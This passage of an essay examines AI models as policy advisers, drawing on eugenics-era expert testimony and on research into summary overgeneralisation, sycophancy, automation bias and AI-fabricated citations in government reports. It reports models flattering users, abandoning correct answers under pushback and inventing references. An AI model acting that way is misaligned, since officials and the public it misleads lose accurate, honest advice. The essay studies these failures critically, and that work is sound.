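| Mental differences are partly inherited | Very wide, including Thomas Hunt Morgan | Morgan said that sound evidence was missing |
| "Feeble-mindedness" is a single recessive trait | Goddard, East, and almost all geneticists around 1917 | Heron, Fisher and Morgan |
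| Sterilizing affected people would soon make it much rarer | Fisher and the Eugenics Society | Punnett, Gill and Tredgold |
| The state should therefore sterilize them | The ERO and many state legislatures | Morgan preferred to study and reform social causes |

Oreskes's position is well supported for the second and third claims in the table, at least by the mid-1920s. Her critics are right about the first claim, and about the second as of 1917, because Aylward and McGuire find that almost all geneticists at that time assumed recessive inheritance. The last claim includes a value judgement, so agreement among geneticists could not have settled it.

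The two readings lead to different remedies for an AI adviser told to report the scientific consensus. If Oreskes is right, the instruction was sound and a better search would have been enough, because an adviser that found Heron, Punnett and Morgan would have reported that the experts disagreed. If her critics are right, even a perfect report of expert opinion would have supported sterilization, and the adviser would have needed to examine Goddard's methods itself. The record supports the critics' reading for 1917, seven years before Virginia's law. By 1925 a good search would have solved much of the problem, provided the adviser asked about each claim separately. The broad question "Do scientists support eugenics?" would probably have got a yes in both years.

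### How language models generalise

Heron and Morgan disappeared because few people read or quoted them. A language model can lose the same information even when summarising a single paper it has in full. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for claims broader than the researchers had made. For example, a model might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general, change "was effective" to "is effective", or turn a finding into a recommendation.

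Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so better general ability had not fixed the problem.

The study also compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds differ from probabilities, so "nearly five times more likely", as this result is often described, slightly overstates it. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, less than three times the human share. The difference is still large, and even the lower end of the interval would mean about 43%.

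Fisher's calculation shows how such changes can alter a contested claim. He calculated that the next generation would have 17.4% fewer cases, assuming that the trait is recessive, one person in 100 has it, partners meet at random and no affected person has children. A summary in the style that Peters and Chin-Yee describe would be "Sterilization reduces mental deficiency by 17%." A citation check would find nothing wrong, because the number is right and the source is real. But the summary omits the assumptions and presents the result as an observed effect of a policy, when nobody had observed such an effect.

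A model can write that sentence without sharing Mallet's motives. Conditions take up space, and a model asked for the main finding in two lines has to leave something out. People who write summaries face the same pressure, as shown by the Eugenics Society's letter to *The Lancet*, which the man who did the calculation helped write. The comparison with human summaries suggests that the models left out conditions more often than people did.

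Companies have since replaced the models in this study, and the rates may be quite different in late 2026. Newer models still had trouble picking out the key findings in Epoch AI's tests, which is some reason for caution. The study's task was also easier than writing a policy brief. Each model only had to summarize one text without broadening the researchers' claim. In a brief, the model must do this for dozens of papers and then describe how they fit together, so small errors in each summary can add up to agreement that the papers do not contain.

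### Two sides and no reasons

An adviser can avoid false certainty by always mentioning the other side, but this can also mislead. In August 1930 a *Lancet* editorial reported that Fisher calculated a 17% reduction in one generation, while "other authorities" expected no appreciable effect for far longer. Both reports were accurate, but the sentence left out that the 17% depended on a starting point of 1 in 100, and that Tredgold's objection came from counting the parents of real patients. Readers could judge the two opinions only by the reputations of the people who held them, and many would have preferred Fisher's because he was a Fellow of the Royal Society.

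The phrase "experts disagree" is equally true when specialists are evenly divided and when one in 50 dissents. False balance is the mistake of presenting a lone dissent as an even split. An adviser in 1940 that gave equal space to Goddard's single factor and Penrose's many causes would have made Goddard's theory look sound when it was already badly undermined. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested with fabricated statistics would probably be bad at avoiding this mistake, because a model that gives good and bad evidence equal weight has little basis for deciding how much space each side deserves.

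Giving more space to the majority would have corrected the mistake in 1940 but caused one in 1917. Including the reason for each position would have helped in both years. For the dispute of 1930, the reasons fit in a few lines. Fisher got 17% by assuming that the condition came from a single recessive gene, that one person in 100 had two copies of it, and that the policy reached everyone affected. Tredgold put the limit at 5% because only one patient in 20 had a certified parent, though some affected parents may never have been certified. Nobody had shown that the condition was a single trait. From this, a minister with no training in genetics could have seen that Tredgold's figure came from patients and Fisher's from a formula, and asked what would happen if the formula's assumptions were wrong.

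## How the client shapes the advice

Even a good summary of the evidence depends on someone wanting to see both sides. Before the Immigration Act of 1924 passed, the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization chose Harry Laughlin as its expert, told him what to study and decided how long his critics could speak. Albert Johnson, the committee's chairman from 1919, already favoured tighter limits on immigration when he invited Laughlin to testify.

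### Choosing the expert and the question

On 16 April 1920 Johnson introduced Laughlin to the committee as a gentleman "who came at our request". Representative John Box of Texas asked what Laughlin would discuss. According to the transcript, Johnson said he presumed it was "checking immigration", and added that the committee would let Laughlin put his statistics in the record. Laughlin had not yet presented any. He went on to offer a policy as well as evidence, recommending that officials examine would-be immigrants in their home towns, where they could also investigate the immigrants' families.

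The committee appointed Laughlin its "expert eugenics agent" that month, and its members chose his next project. Box, Johnson and William Vaile asked for the study at the 1920 hearing, as Laughlin reminded Box when he returned in November 1922 with his figures on inmates. Laughlin called it "a study in comparative degeneracy". Before Laughlin had explained his method, Johnson told the committee that he had examined the data and charts and found them "both biologically and statistically thorough, and apparently sound".

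The committee's question limited what the study could find. A comparison of illness, crime and dependency might rank Italians above or below Swedes, but it could not show what either group contributed to the country. In April 1924, Representative Emanuel Celler of New York, an opponent of the bill, used a study of 26,000 naturalization papers to compare for the House how long immigrants from each country had lived in the United States before becoming citizens. The average was 10.6 years. Greeks took 8.6, Russians and Poles 9.6, the English 11.7 and Canadians 16.4.

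Celler offered this as a rough test of willingness to join American life, and most of the nationalities that the bill would restrict did well on it. Vaile replied that Canadians had a government like America's to give up, while people from Turkey had nothing to lose. His objection was reasonable, since how quickly people naturalize depends on much besides loyalty. But the committee had accepted asylum figures, which are open to the same objection because many things other than heredity affect them.

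### A few minutes for Herbert Jennings

Jennings began checking Laughlin's work because a magazine asked him to. In June 1923 Bruno Lasker of *The Survey* wrote to him that the report would be "difficult to combat if true", and that opponents of restriction would hear about it whenever they asked for a more liberal policy. According to Mezzano, Jennings had his seminar students go through the data as an exercise in how statistics can mislead. He published his criticism that December. He had no special fondness for Italians, and as a young man in Naples had called the city's people "worthless, dirty, indecent, vicious", though he later admitted he might have been unfair.

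Johnson added Jennings to the witness list only after Celler complained that it was biased. The committee had invited Madison Grant and several popular writers who favoured restriction, but no prominent biologist. Jennings appeared on the afternoon of Friday 4 January 1924, along with five other speakers. He had a few minutes, and the committee told him to put his case in writing. His statement fills about four pages of the printed hearings. The following week Johnson wrote that he "regrets exceedingly" having called Jennings on such a crowded day.

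By then Johnson had made up his mind. In early December, before the hearings on his bill began, he had written to an ally that members of both houses already considered the biological questions settled. When Laughlin testified again in March and complained about his critics, Johnson told him not to worry about them. Laughlin said that Jennings was the only critic he had to take seriously, then interpreted Jennings's figures as agreeing with his own.

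Mezzano argues that the critics lost mainly because their science was complicated. Eugenicists could state their case in three words, "like produces like," while Jennings had to explain that many genes interact with the environment to produce a single trait. The committee made this disadvantage worse by giving the critics less time. Other geneticists did little to help Jennings. Johnson received thousands of letters about the bill, including several dozen from leading eugenicists, but none from a geneticist or biologist.

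Celler made the fullest attack on Laughlin's report during the House debate. In the Congressional Record (1924) for 8 April, he called it "vicious" and claimed that Johnson had privately admitted it contained inaccuracies, though the committee kept circulating it. He named six anthropologists the committee could have called, among them Franz Boas of Columbia University and Aleš Hrdlička of the National Museum. He also applied Laughlin's method to a group that Laughlin had not been asked about, and found that by this measure native-born white Americans were about eight times as likely as Black Americans to be "feeble-minded". Celler said the survey had missed most Black patients because southern states had few institutions for them.

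This was an excellent argument, because few of the bill's supporters would have accepted what the method implied about white Americans. But Celler never made it aloud. His speaking time had run out, so he added the passage to the printed record afterwards, as House rules allowed. The House passed the bill four days later, with 71 members voting against it.

### Did eugenics cause the 1924 Act?

Historians disagree about how much Laughlin's evidence mattered. *Eugenics and the Immigration Restriction Movement in the Progressive Era* (Miller, 2023) argues that eugenicists led the movement that reversed American immigration policy. The Migration Policy Institute, an American research organisation, says eugenics strongly influenced the people who wrote the law. An essay published by Bunk, a history website, accepts that race science helped prepare the way for the Act but denies that it was the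 sole cause.

The timing supports the first view. In 1921 Congress passed a temporary law that capped immigration from each country at 3% of the people born there who were counted in the 1910 census. Its sponsors mostly talked about jobs. In 1923 Johnson proposed lowering the cap to 2% and using the 1890 census, but he failed. Eugenicists then campaigned hard in the press, and in 1924 supporters of the same formula talked constantly about blood and heredity. Celler, who was well placed to know, wrote that the quotas were "in part founded" on Laughlin's report.

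Laughlin (1924) gave the committee his own version of this history on 8 March, in *Europe as an emigrant-exporting continent*. He said America had first thought of itself as an asylum for the oppressed, then judged immigrants by their economic value, and was now adopting a "biological or eugenical basis". He counted the 1921 law as a step in this direction, although its sponsors had defended it on economic grounds. Neither man was a neutral witness, since Laughlin wanted credit for the change and Celler wanted to show that the bill rested on bad science.

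The House committee, which had heard Laughlin at length, voted 15 to 2 for Johnson's bill. The Senate committee heard few biological arguments and preferred the 1910 census. This difference fits the idea that the evidence changed votes, but different starting opinions could explain most of it. Johnson had helped choose what his committee heard, and the Senate committee's chairman, LeBaron Colt, already disliked discriminating between nationalities. The senators had also read the House testimony.

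The evidence for the second view starts long before Laughlin. According to King's *Making Americans*, southern and eastern Europe supplied 13.1% of European immigrants in 1882 and 81% in 1907, and campaigners were demanding restrictions by the 1890s. President Cleveland vetoed a literacy test in 1897, and Congress finally enacted one in 1917. By then, a government commission led by Senator William Dillingham had spent four years dividing immigrants into a desirable "old" group and an undesirable "new" one. These dates rule out Laughlin as the origin of the demand for restrictions, but they don't rule out the influence of science, because King finds racial theories in the commission's work too.

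The committee's stated reasons were also mostly about other things. According to JTA's 1924 news report *House Immigration Committee Files Majority Report on Johnson Bill*, the majority warned of record immigration, crowded cities and newcomers who were slow to assimilate, and cited public demand. Intelligence tests, often blamed for the Act, were mentioned only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, and then critically, according to research by Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein cited in Econlib (2011). Members quoted Laughlin's asylum figures much more often, though.

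The exemption of the Western Hemisphere from the quotas may be more revealing. Eugenicists were alarmed by Mexican immigration, as Teaching American History's *Emigration and Immigration* points out, but Penn Today explains that the exemption kept migrant workers available to farms and industry. Congress would have had no reason to exempt Mexico if heredity had been the deciding consideration, so it evidently gave more weight to the demand for cheap labour.

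Some supporters said openly that their case did not depend on biology, so no correction to Laughlin's tables could have answered it. Vaile told the House on 8 April that they did not claim the "Nordic" race was the best in the world. He praised Czech workers, Jewish businessmen and Italian artists, then argued that northern Europeans had made the country and did not intend to let others change it.

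The most direct evidence comes from Representative John Jacob Rogers of Massachusetts, a supporter of restriction. On 12 April 1924 he told the House that there was only one reason to use the 1890 census, "so that you shall reach a result which you want" (Congressional Record, 1924). Rogers proposed dividing 200,000 places a year according to the ancestry of the whole population, leaving out the descendants of slaves. He said the results would be fairly similar to those from the 1890 census, with differences of 10 to 15% or more for some nationalities, but his method would look fair. The final Act used the 1890 census at first and a version of the ancestry plan from 1929. Congress therefore had a way to reach much the same result without any statistics on asylums.

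The evidence suggests that Congress would probably have restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe even without Laughlin. His work may have helped Johnson's formula win in 1924 after it failed in 1923, but nobody can separate his influence from that of the press campaign and the public mood.

Laundering matters even if the science was only a justification. In an interview with the World Socialist Web Site (2024), the writer Daniel Okrent describes how Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had pursued immigration restriction for about 20 years, allied himself with the eugenicists. Lodge could then say that he was excluding people because of their "ethnic inferiority" and not because he disliked Jews or Italians. Voters find it much harder to reject what looks like a scientific finding than a politician's dislike of Italians. Undecided members could vote for the bill without feeling prejudiced,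 and opponents such as Lasker had to find a geneticist before they could reply. An accurate report might not have changed the law, but more members would have had to defend the policy on its real grounds, as Vaile did.

### Getting the answer one wants from a model

Johnson needed years, a willing expert and control of a committee to get the advice he wanted. An official with an AI adviser may only need to phrase the question differently. The instruction "Summarise the evidence that phone bans improve pupils' mental health" covers only one side of the dispute, so a model that follows it perfectly will leave out the studies that found no effect. The official may not notice, because the instruction sounds like a neutral request for research.

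Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person asking or supply what they want. A sycophantic model changes its answer to a factual question to match the one the user seems to prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The researchers traced part of the problem to training models on people's ratings of answers, because people sometimes rate a well-written answer that agrees with them above a correct one.

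An official can also push back after the model has answered. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. About three-quarters of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but in 15% of all cases the models replaced a right answer with a wrong one, most often when the objection included a citation. An official who replies with a report from a friendly think tank is making this kind of objection. The models tested are old by late 2026, and current ones may resist better or worse.

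Even a model with no sycophancy at all gives somewhat different answers when asked again. Suppose that it supports a claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One supportive answer then triples the odds that the claim is true. Now suppose that the official keeps asking, stops at the first supportive answer and shows the minister only that one. If the answers vary independently, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is:

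1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a supportive answer on each attempt

The table starts with a claim that has odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a supportive answer if true | Chance if false | Odds multiplied by | Probability the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 23% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% | 1.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 1.5 | 13% |
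| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 10% |

After ten attempts the supportive answer is almost worthless as evidence, because the official would probably have got one either way. The minister sees the same text in every row and cannot tell which row applies. Even an honest official who believes that phone bans work will naturally treat an unfavourable answer as a sign of a badly worded question and try again.

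Asking a question repeatedly can also make advice more reliable. If the official asks it ten times, varying the wording to favor different sides, and reports all ten answers, the minister will learn how much the conclusion depends on the wording.

### Who sets the model's behaviour

An AI adviser's clients include the company that makes the model as well as the officials who use it. The company decides how to train the model and writes its standing instructions, which users usually can't see. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The following month Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing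 instructions. Users noticed both faults because they were obvious, but a small change in how a model describes one disputed body of research would be much harder to detect.

Governments set rules too. China's 2023 regulations require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The United States has used its power as a customer. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, warns that "ideological biases or social agendas" can make a model's output less accurate. It requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

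Under the first, models must prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). Under the second, models must not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

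The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set out the detailed rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum issued on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply enough information to show that they comply, such as summaries of training and evaluation scores, but CDO Magazine reports that agencies should not ask for model weights, the numbers that make up the model. According to the White House's text, the order also requires contracts to charge a vendor for decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the rules and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time. The memorandum is still in force in December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased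 AI principles* lists an expiry date of 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director intervenes.

Supporters see the order as protection against developers who put their politics ahead of the facts. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures of them. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the rules largely as disclosure requirements and advises vendors to check new contract clauses carefully. Critics, including Senator Ed Markey, fear that companies will have a financial reason to avoid answers that displease the administration.

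The rule on uncertainty is good. An AI adviser that reliably followed it would tell a minister that the phone studies disagree, which laundering hides. But it is hard to decide which claims are uncertain and which are ideological. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Researchers disagree about how far discrimination explains gaps in pay or arrests, which is partly an empirical question. A model that treats discrimination as the proven cause launders a contested claim, and so does a model that dismisses it as dogma. A vendor that fears losing a contract has more reason to avoid the first mistake than the second.

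A neutrality rule would not have stopped Johnson's committee from using Laughlin's figures, because Johnson considered them sound science and Laughlin told the committee that he was "simply a scientific investigator". An agency that judges whether its own adviser is neutral is in much the same position. The American rules also leave the agency free to ask for one-sided advice, because they restrict the judgements that developers build in, not those that users request.

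### A hired expert and an AI adviser

Laughlin needed two and a half years and the cooperation of hundreds of institutions to answer the committee's 1920 question. An AI adviser can answer in minutes for very little money. Most officials will use this speed for ordinary work, but it also makes it easier for an official to keep asking until they get the advice they want. If Laughlin had reported that Italians were no more prone to insanity than anyone else, Johnson would have needed a new expert and perhaps another two years, and the first report would still have existed. An official can delete a model's unwelcome answer and replace it in minutes.

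AI advisers make criticism easy to get, as well as advice. Celler had to complain before the committee would hear Jennings, and Jennings had to travel to Washington to speak for a few minutes. An official today can ask a model for the strongest objections to a study and read them immediately. This helps officials who want to know whether they are wrong, but others can ignore the objections, as Johnson ignored a detailed criticism from a leading geneticist.

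A human expert has a reputation to lose, which should discourage false advice. Laughlin used this argument, telling the committee that his position at the Carnegie Institution prevented him from acting as an advocate. But his reputation with politicians grew because he supplied what they wanted, and in the same year Virginia used him as an expert in its case for sterilizing Carrie Buck. Reputation restrains experts only if the people who judge them care about accuracy. A model has no career, but its developer has customers, who may prefer agreeable answers. Those many customers also want different things, so the developer could lose some of them by pleasing one government too obviously.

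The clearest advantage of an AI adviser is the record it can leave. Laughlin happened to mention at a public hearing that Johnson, Box and Vaile had asked for the study of "degeneracy", which is how historians know about the request, but they can't recover what was said at private dinners. A chat log can preserve every question, every rejected answer and the wording of the prompt that produced the answer used in the brief. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. They showed that he had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. The magazine could not have obtained such records from a minister who used a personal account or an office that deleted its logs each week.

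## Why officials do not check

Officials often accept AI advice without checking it, partly because of automation bias, the human tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs. Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't remove this bias. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes researchers, journalists and government consultants who let AI errors into their work, some of them well aware that AI is fallible. One of them wrote a book about how AI shapes public discourse and later acknowledged that the book contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations.

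### Automation bias in the laboratory

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid when gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

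Researchers distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. An official makes an error of omission by failing to notice that a brief leaves out an important study, and an error of commission by repeating a false statement from the brief. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because nothing in the brief points to the missing study.

Experienced people are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but it still happens often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists could check each suggestion against the scan, whereas a minister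 usually has only the brief to go on.

In the experiment closest to policy work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic business tasks. In one task, a spreadsheet suggested the wrong answer, and the consultants needed details from interview notes to correct it. About 84% of those working without AI got the answer right, but those using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Graders still rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued, even when they were wrong, so a manager who judged the work on those qualities would have been misled.

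### Experiments with officials

Findings from studies of public officials are more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither the public nor the civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert.

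This result is reassuring about machines in particular, but doesn't show that the civil servants checked enough. People who trusted experts and algorithms equally, but too much, would produce the same result. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits.

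Officials may check selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just Like I Thought'*, showed 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explaining how the system reached a recommendation did not change their trust. This is better than blind obedience, but it means that officials scrutinise agreeable advice least, and a sycophantic model will give them a lot of it.

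Some professionals trust algorithms too little. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Weight measures how far people move their estimate toward the advice, so someone who first guesses 40%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. But a group of 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

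A general warning to distrust AI could therefore make some officials worse at their jobs. They need to know which statements to doubt, but none of these experiments tested whether officials can find the weak statement in a written summary of research. The teacher and police studies used short predictions, and the security professionals estimated numbers. An evidence brief gives readers more to check than a prediction or an estimate does, along with more reasons to believe it.

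### Why a page full of facts persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 76,977 British adults. Participants gave their views on a political issue, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then gave their views again. The study covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

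Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, about 78% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to concentrate on providing information.

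A model asked for 20 facts instead of five will probably include some that are less certain, and most readers can't tell which ones, so the trade-off need not mean that people prefer falsehoods. The instruction that caused the problem also sounds harmless, and an official who asks for "a detailed brief with plenty of evidence" is asking for much the same thing.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in conversations with nearly 6,000 people before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models persuaded people mostly with factual claims and evidence, and were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Some of the claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates.

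Both studies tested the public, not policymakers. Officials know more about their subjects than most voters do, and they have colleagues who may disagree with them. But the voters knew they were talking to an AI system, while a minister may receive the same text from a trusted official with no sign of where it came from.

### Too little time and too many reviewers

Even an official who doubts a brief may not have time to check it. Suppose the brief on phone bans cites all 40 studies. Confirming that they exist takes perhaps a minute each, or 40 minutes in total. Reading each for half an hour, to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it, takes 20 hours. If the minister wants the brief the same afternoon, the official has time to confirm that the studies exist but not to read them all.

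When a government has several people review a document, each may assume that another has checked the references. Suppose four people sign a document in turn, and each would have a 50% chance of finding a false reference if working alone. If they all check independently, the chance that all four miss it is about 6%. If each relies on the others and makes only a token check, with a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all four miss it rises to 66%, even though the document carries the same four signatures.

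*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person helps catch a computer's mistakes. In a flight simulation, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the same team, found that people made fewer of these errors if they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants were students, but the two results suggest that making one named person answerable for the evidence may help more than adding another signature.

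South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment at meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). News24 then discovered that the draft cited fictitious research. George reports that at least six of its 67 academic references (9%) were false, although DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) puts the share at 10% or more, which would mean at least seven.

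On 26 April, 16 days after publication, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, which had called for "vigilant human oversight" of AI. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that he has since said his side was "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft. But his side had evidently concentrated on the text. The title of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from his explanation.

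Malatsi wrote that the "most plausible explanation" for the fake references was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. Scroll.in, which quotes his statement, describes the withdrawal as the first time a government has withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations. The department suspended two officials, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, and the minister appointed an independent expert panel to review a new draft.

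The correction has been slow. In May the department hoped to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027 (Reuters, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, 2026). By October it was aiming only to get the draft to the Cabinet by March, with public comment after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). In November the officials rewriting it told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026).

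*Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, an essay by a researcher who took part in the consultations, argues against starting the policy over. It says that much of the draft was sound, and that the government should verify and correct the sources and republish the draft quickly because companies are already negotiating large AI investments with the government. This is a good argument for the parts of a policy that rest on values or law, such as a right to challenge an AI decision. It is weaker for proposals that depend on empirical claims, because the false references leave readers unsure whether the drafters had any evidence for them.

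### Governments that kept their conclusions

Other governments and their advisers have corrected the references and kept the text. In May 2025 the White House published an assessment of children's health by its Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The assessment had 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of its sources did not appear to exist.

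The two NOTUS reporters used simple methods. They looked in the journals' tables of contents, searched for the titles and wrote to the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes replied that she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name. A search for the exact title of another paper, on steroids for children with asthma, found only the MAHA report itself.

The Washington Post found a more direct sign of AI use in dozens of the footnotes, which contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's products attach to references. The health department told NOTUS that it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that the report's substance was unchanged, but did not mention AI. The administration removed the seven references, but NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked the department's new rules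 for teen pregnancy grants, partly because the grant documents cited studies that appeared not to exist, according to HealthDay (2026).

Governments also buy advice from consultants, which adds another organisation that might have checked the sources. In 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health staffing plan, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* found at least four false citations in it. The plan used one to support its claim that paying nurses to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author of the cited paper, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

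Deloitte admitted that it had "selectively used" AI for a small number of research citations, though not to write the report, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. It said the corrections would not affect the findings and stood by its recommendations. Newfoundland and Labrador asked the firm to check its work and began reviewing the province's own guidelines. This was the province's second such case in a few months, after Radio-Canada found false citations in a major education report.

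Deloitte's Australian firm had just had the same problem. A researcher found that its report for the Australian government cited papers that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and disclosed in a new version that it had used a Microsoft-hosted OpenAI model. It did not link the errors to the model, and said that using AI had not affected the findings or recommendations.

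If Deloitte is right that removing a reference changes nothing, the reference was not the reason for the conclusion. The consultants may have had other evidence, such as interviews or their own data, in which case they should cite that. Otherwise, someone wrote the sentence first and looked for a source afterwards. Replacing a false reference with a real one repeats this process, because it means searching for a paper that agrees with a sentence already in print. The new reference may be excellent, but that search was not designed to find studies that disagree.

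The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, made its mistakes in its own field. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two of its 2025 reports when links to the sources did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. One supposed Microsoft web address contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted to "human errors" and to using AI for "minor editorial revisions". It corrected references in the report in December 2025 and January 2026 but has not withdrawn it.

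### How many references to check

In all five cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. A small random check beforehand would have caught some of them. If *m* of a document's *n* references are false and a reviewer picks *k* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The table applies the formula to the errors reported in three of the documents.

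| Document | Known false or wrong references | Chance with 10 checks | With 20 checks | With 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African draft | 6 of 67 | 64% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 42% | 67% | 94% |
| MAHA report | 7 of 522 | 13% | 24% | 51% |

Checking twenty references would probably have stopped the South African draft, but it would have missed the nonexistent studies in the MAHA report three times out of four. At least 21 of the MAHA report's links were dead, which might still have made a reviewer suspicious. Checking all 522 of its references at a minute each would have taken about nine hours, and software can do most of that work much faster. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined the ENISA report, said that "all it would have taken was one click".

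Better models may fabricate fewer references, but officials may still not notice the ones that remain. George cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, invented about one reference in five and did worse on obscure topics than on well-known ones. Officials are also least likely to recognise a wrong title or author when the topic is obscure.

### Real references to weak evidence

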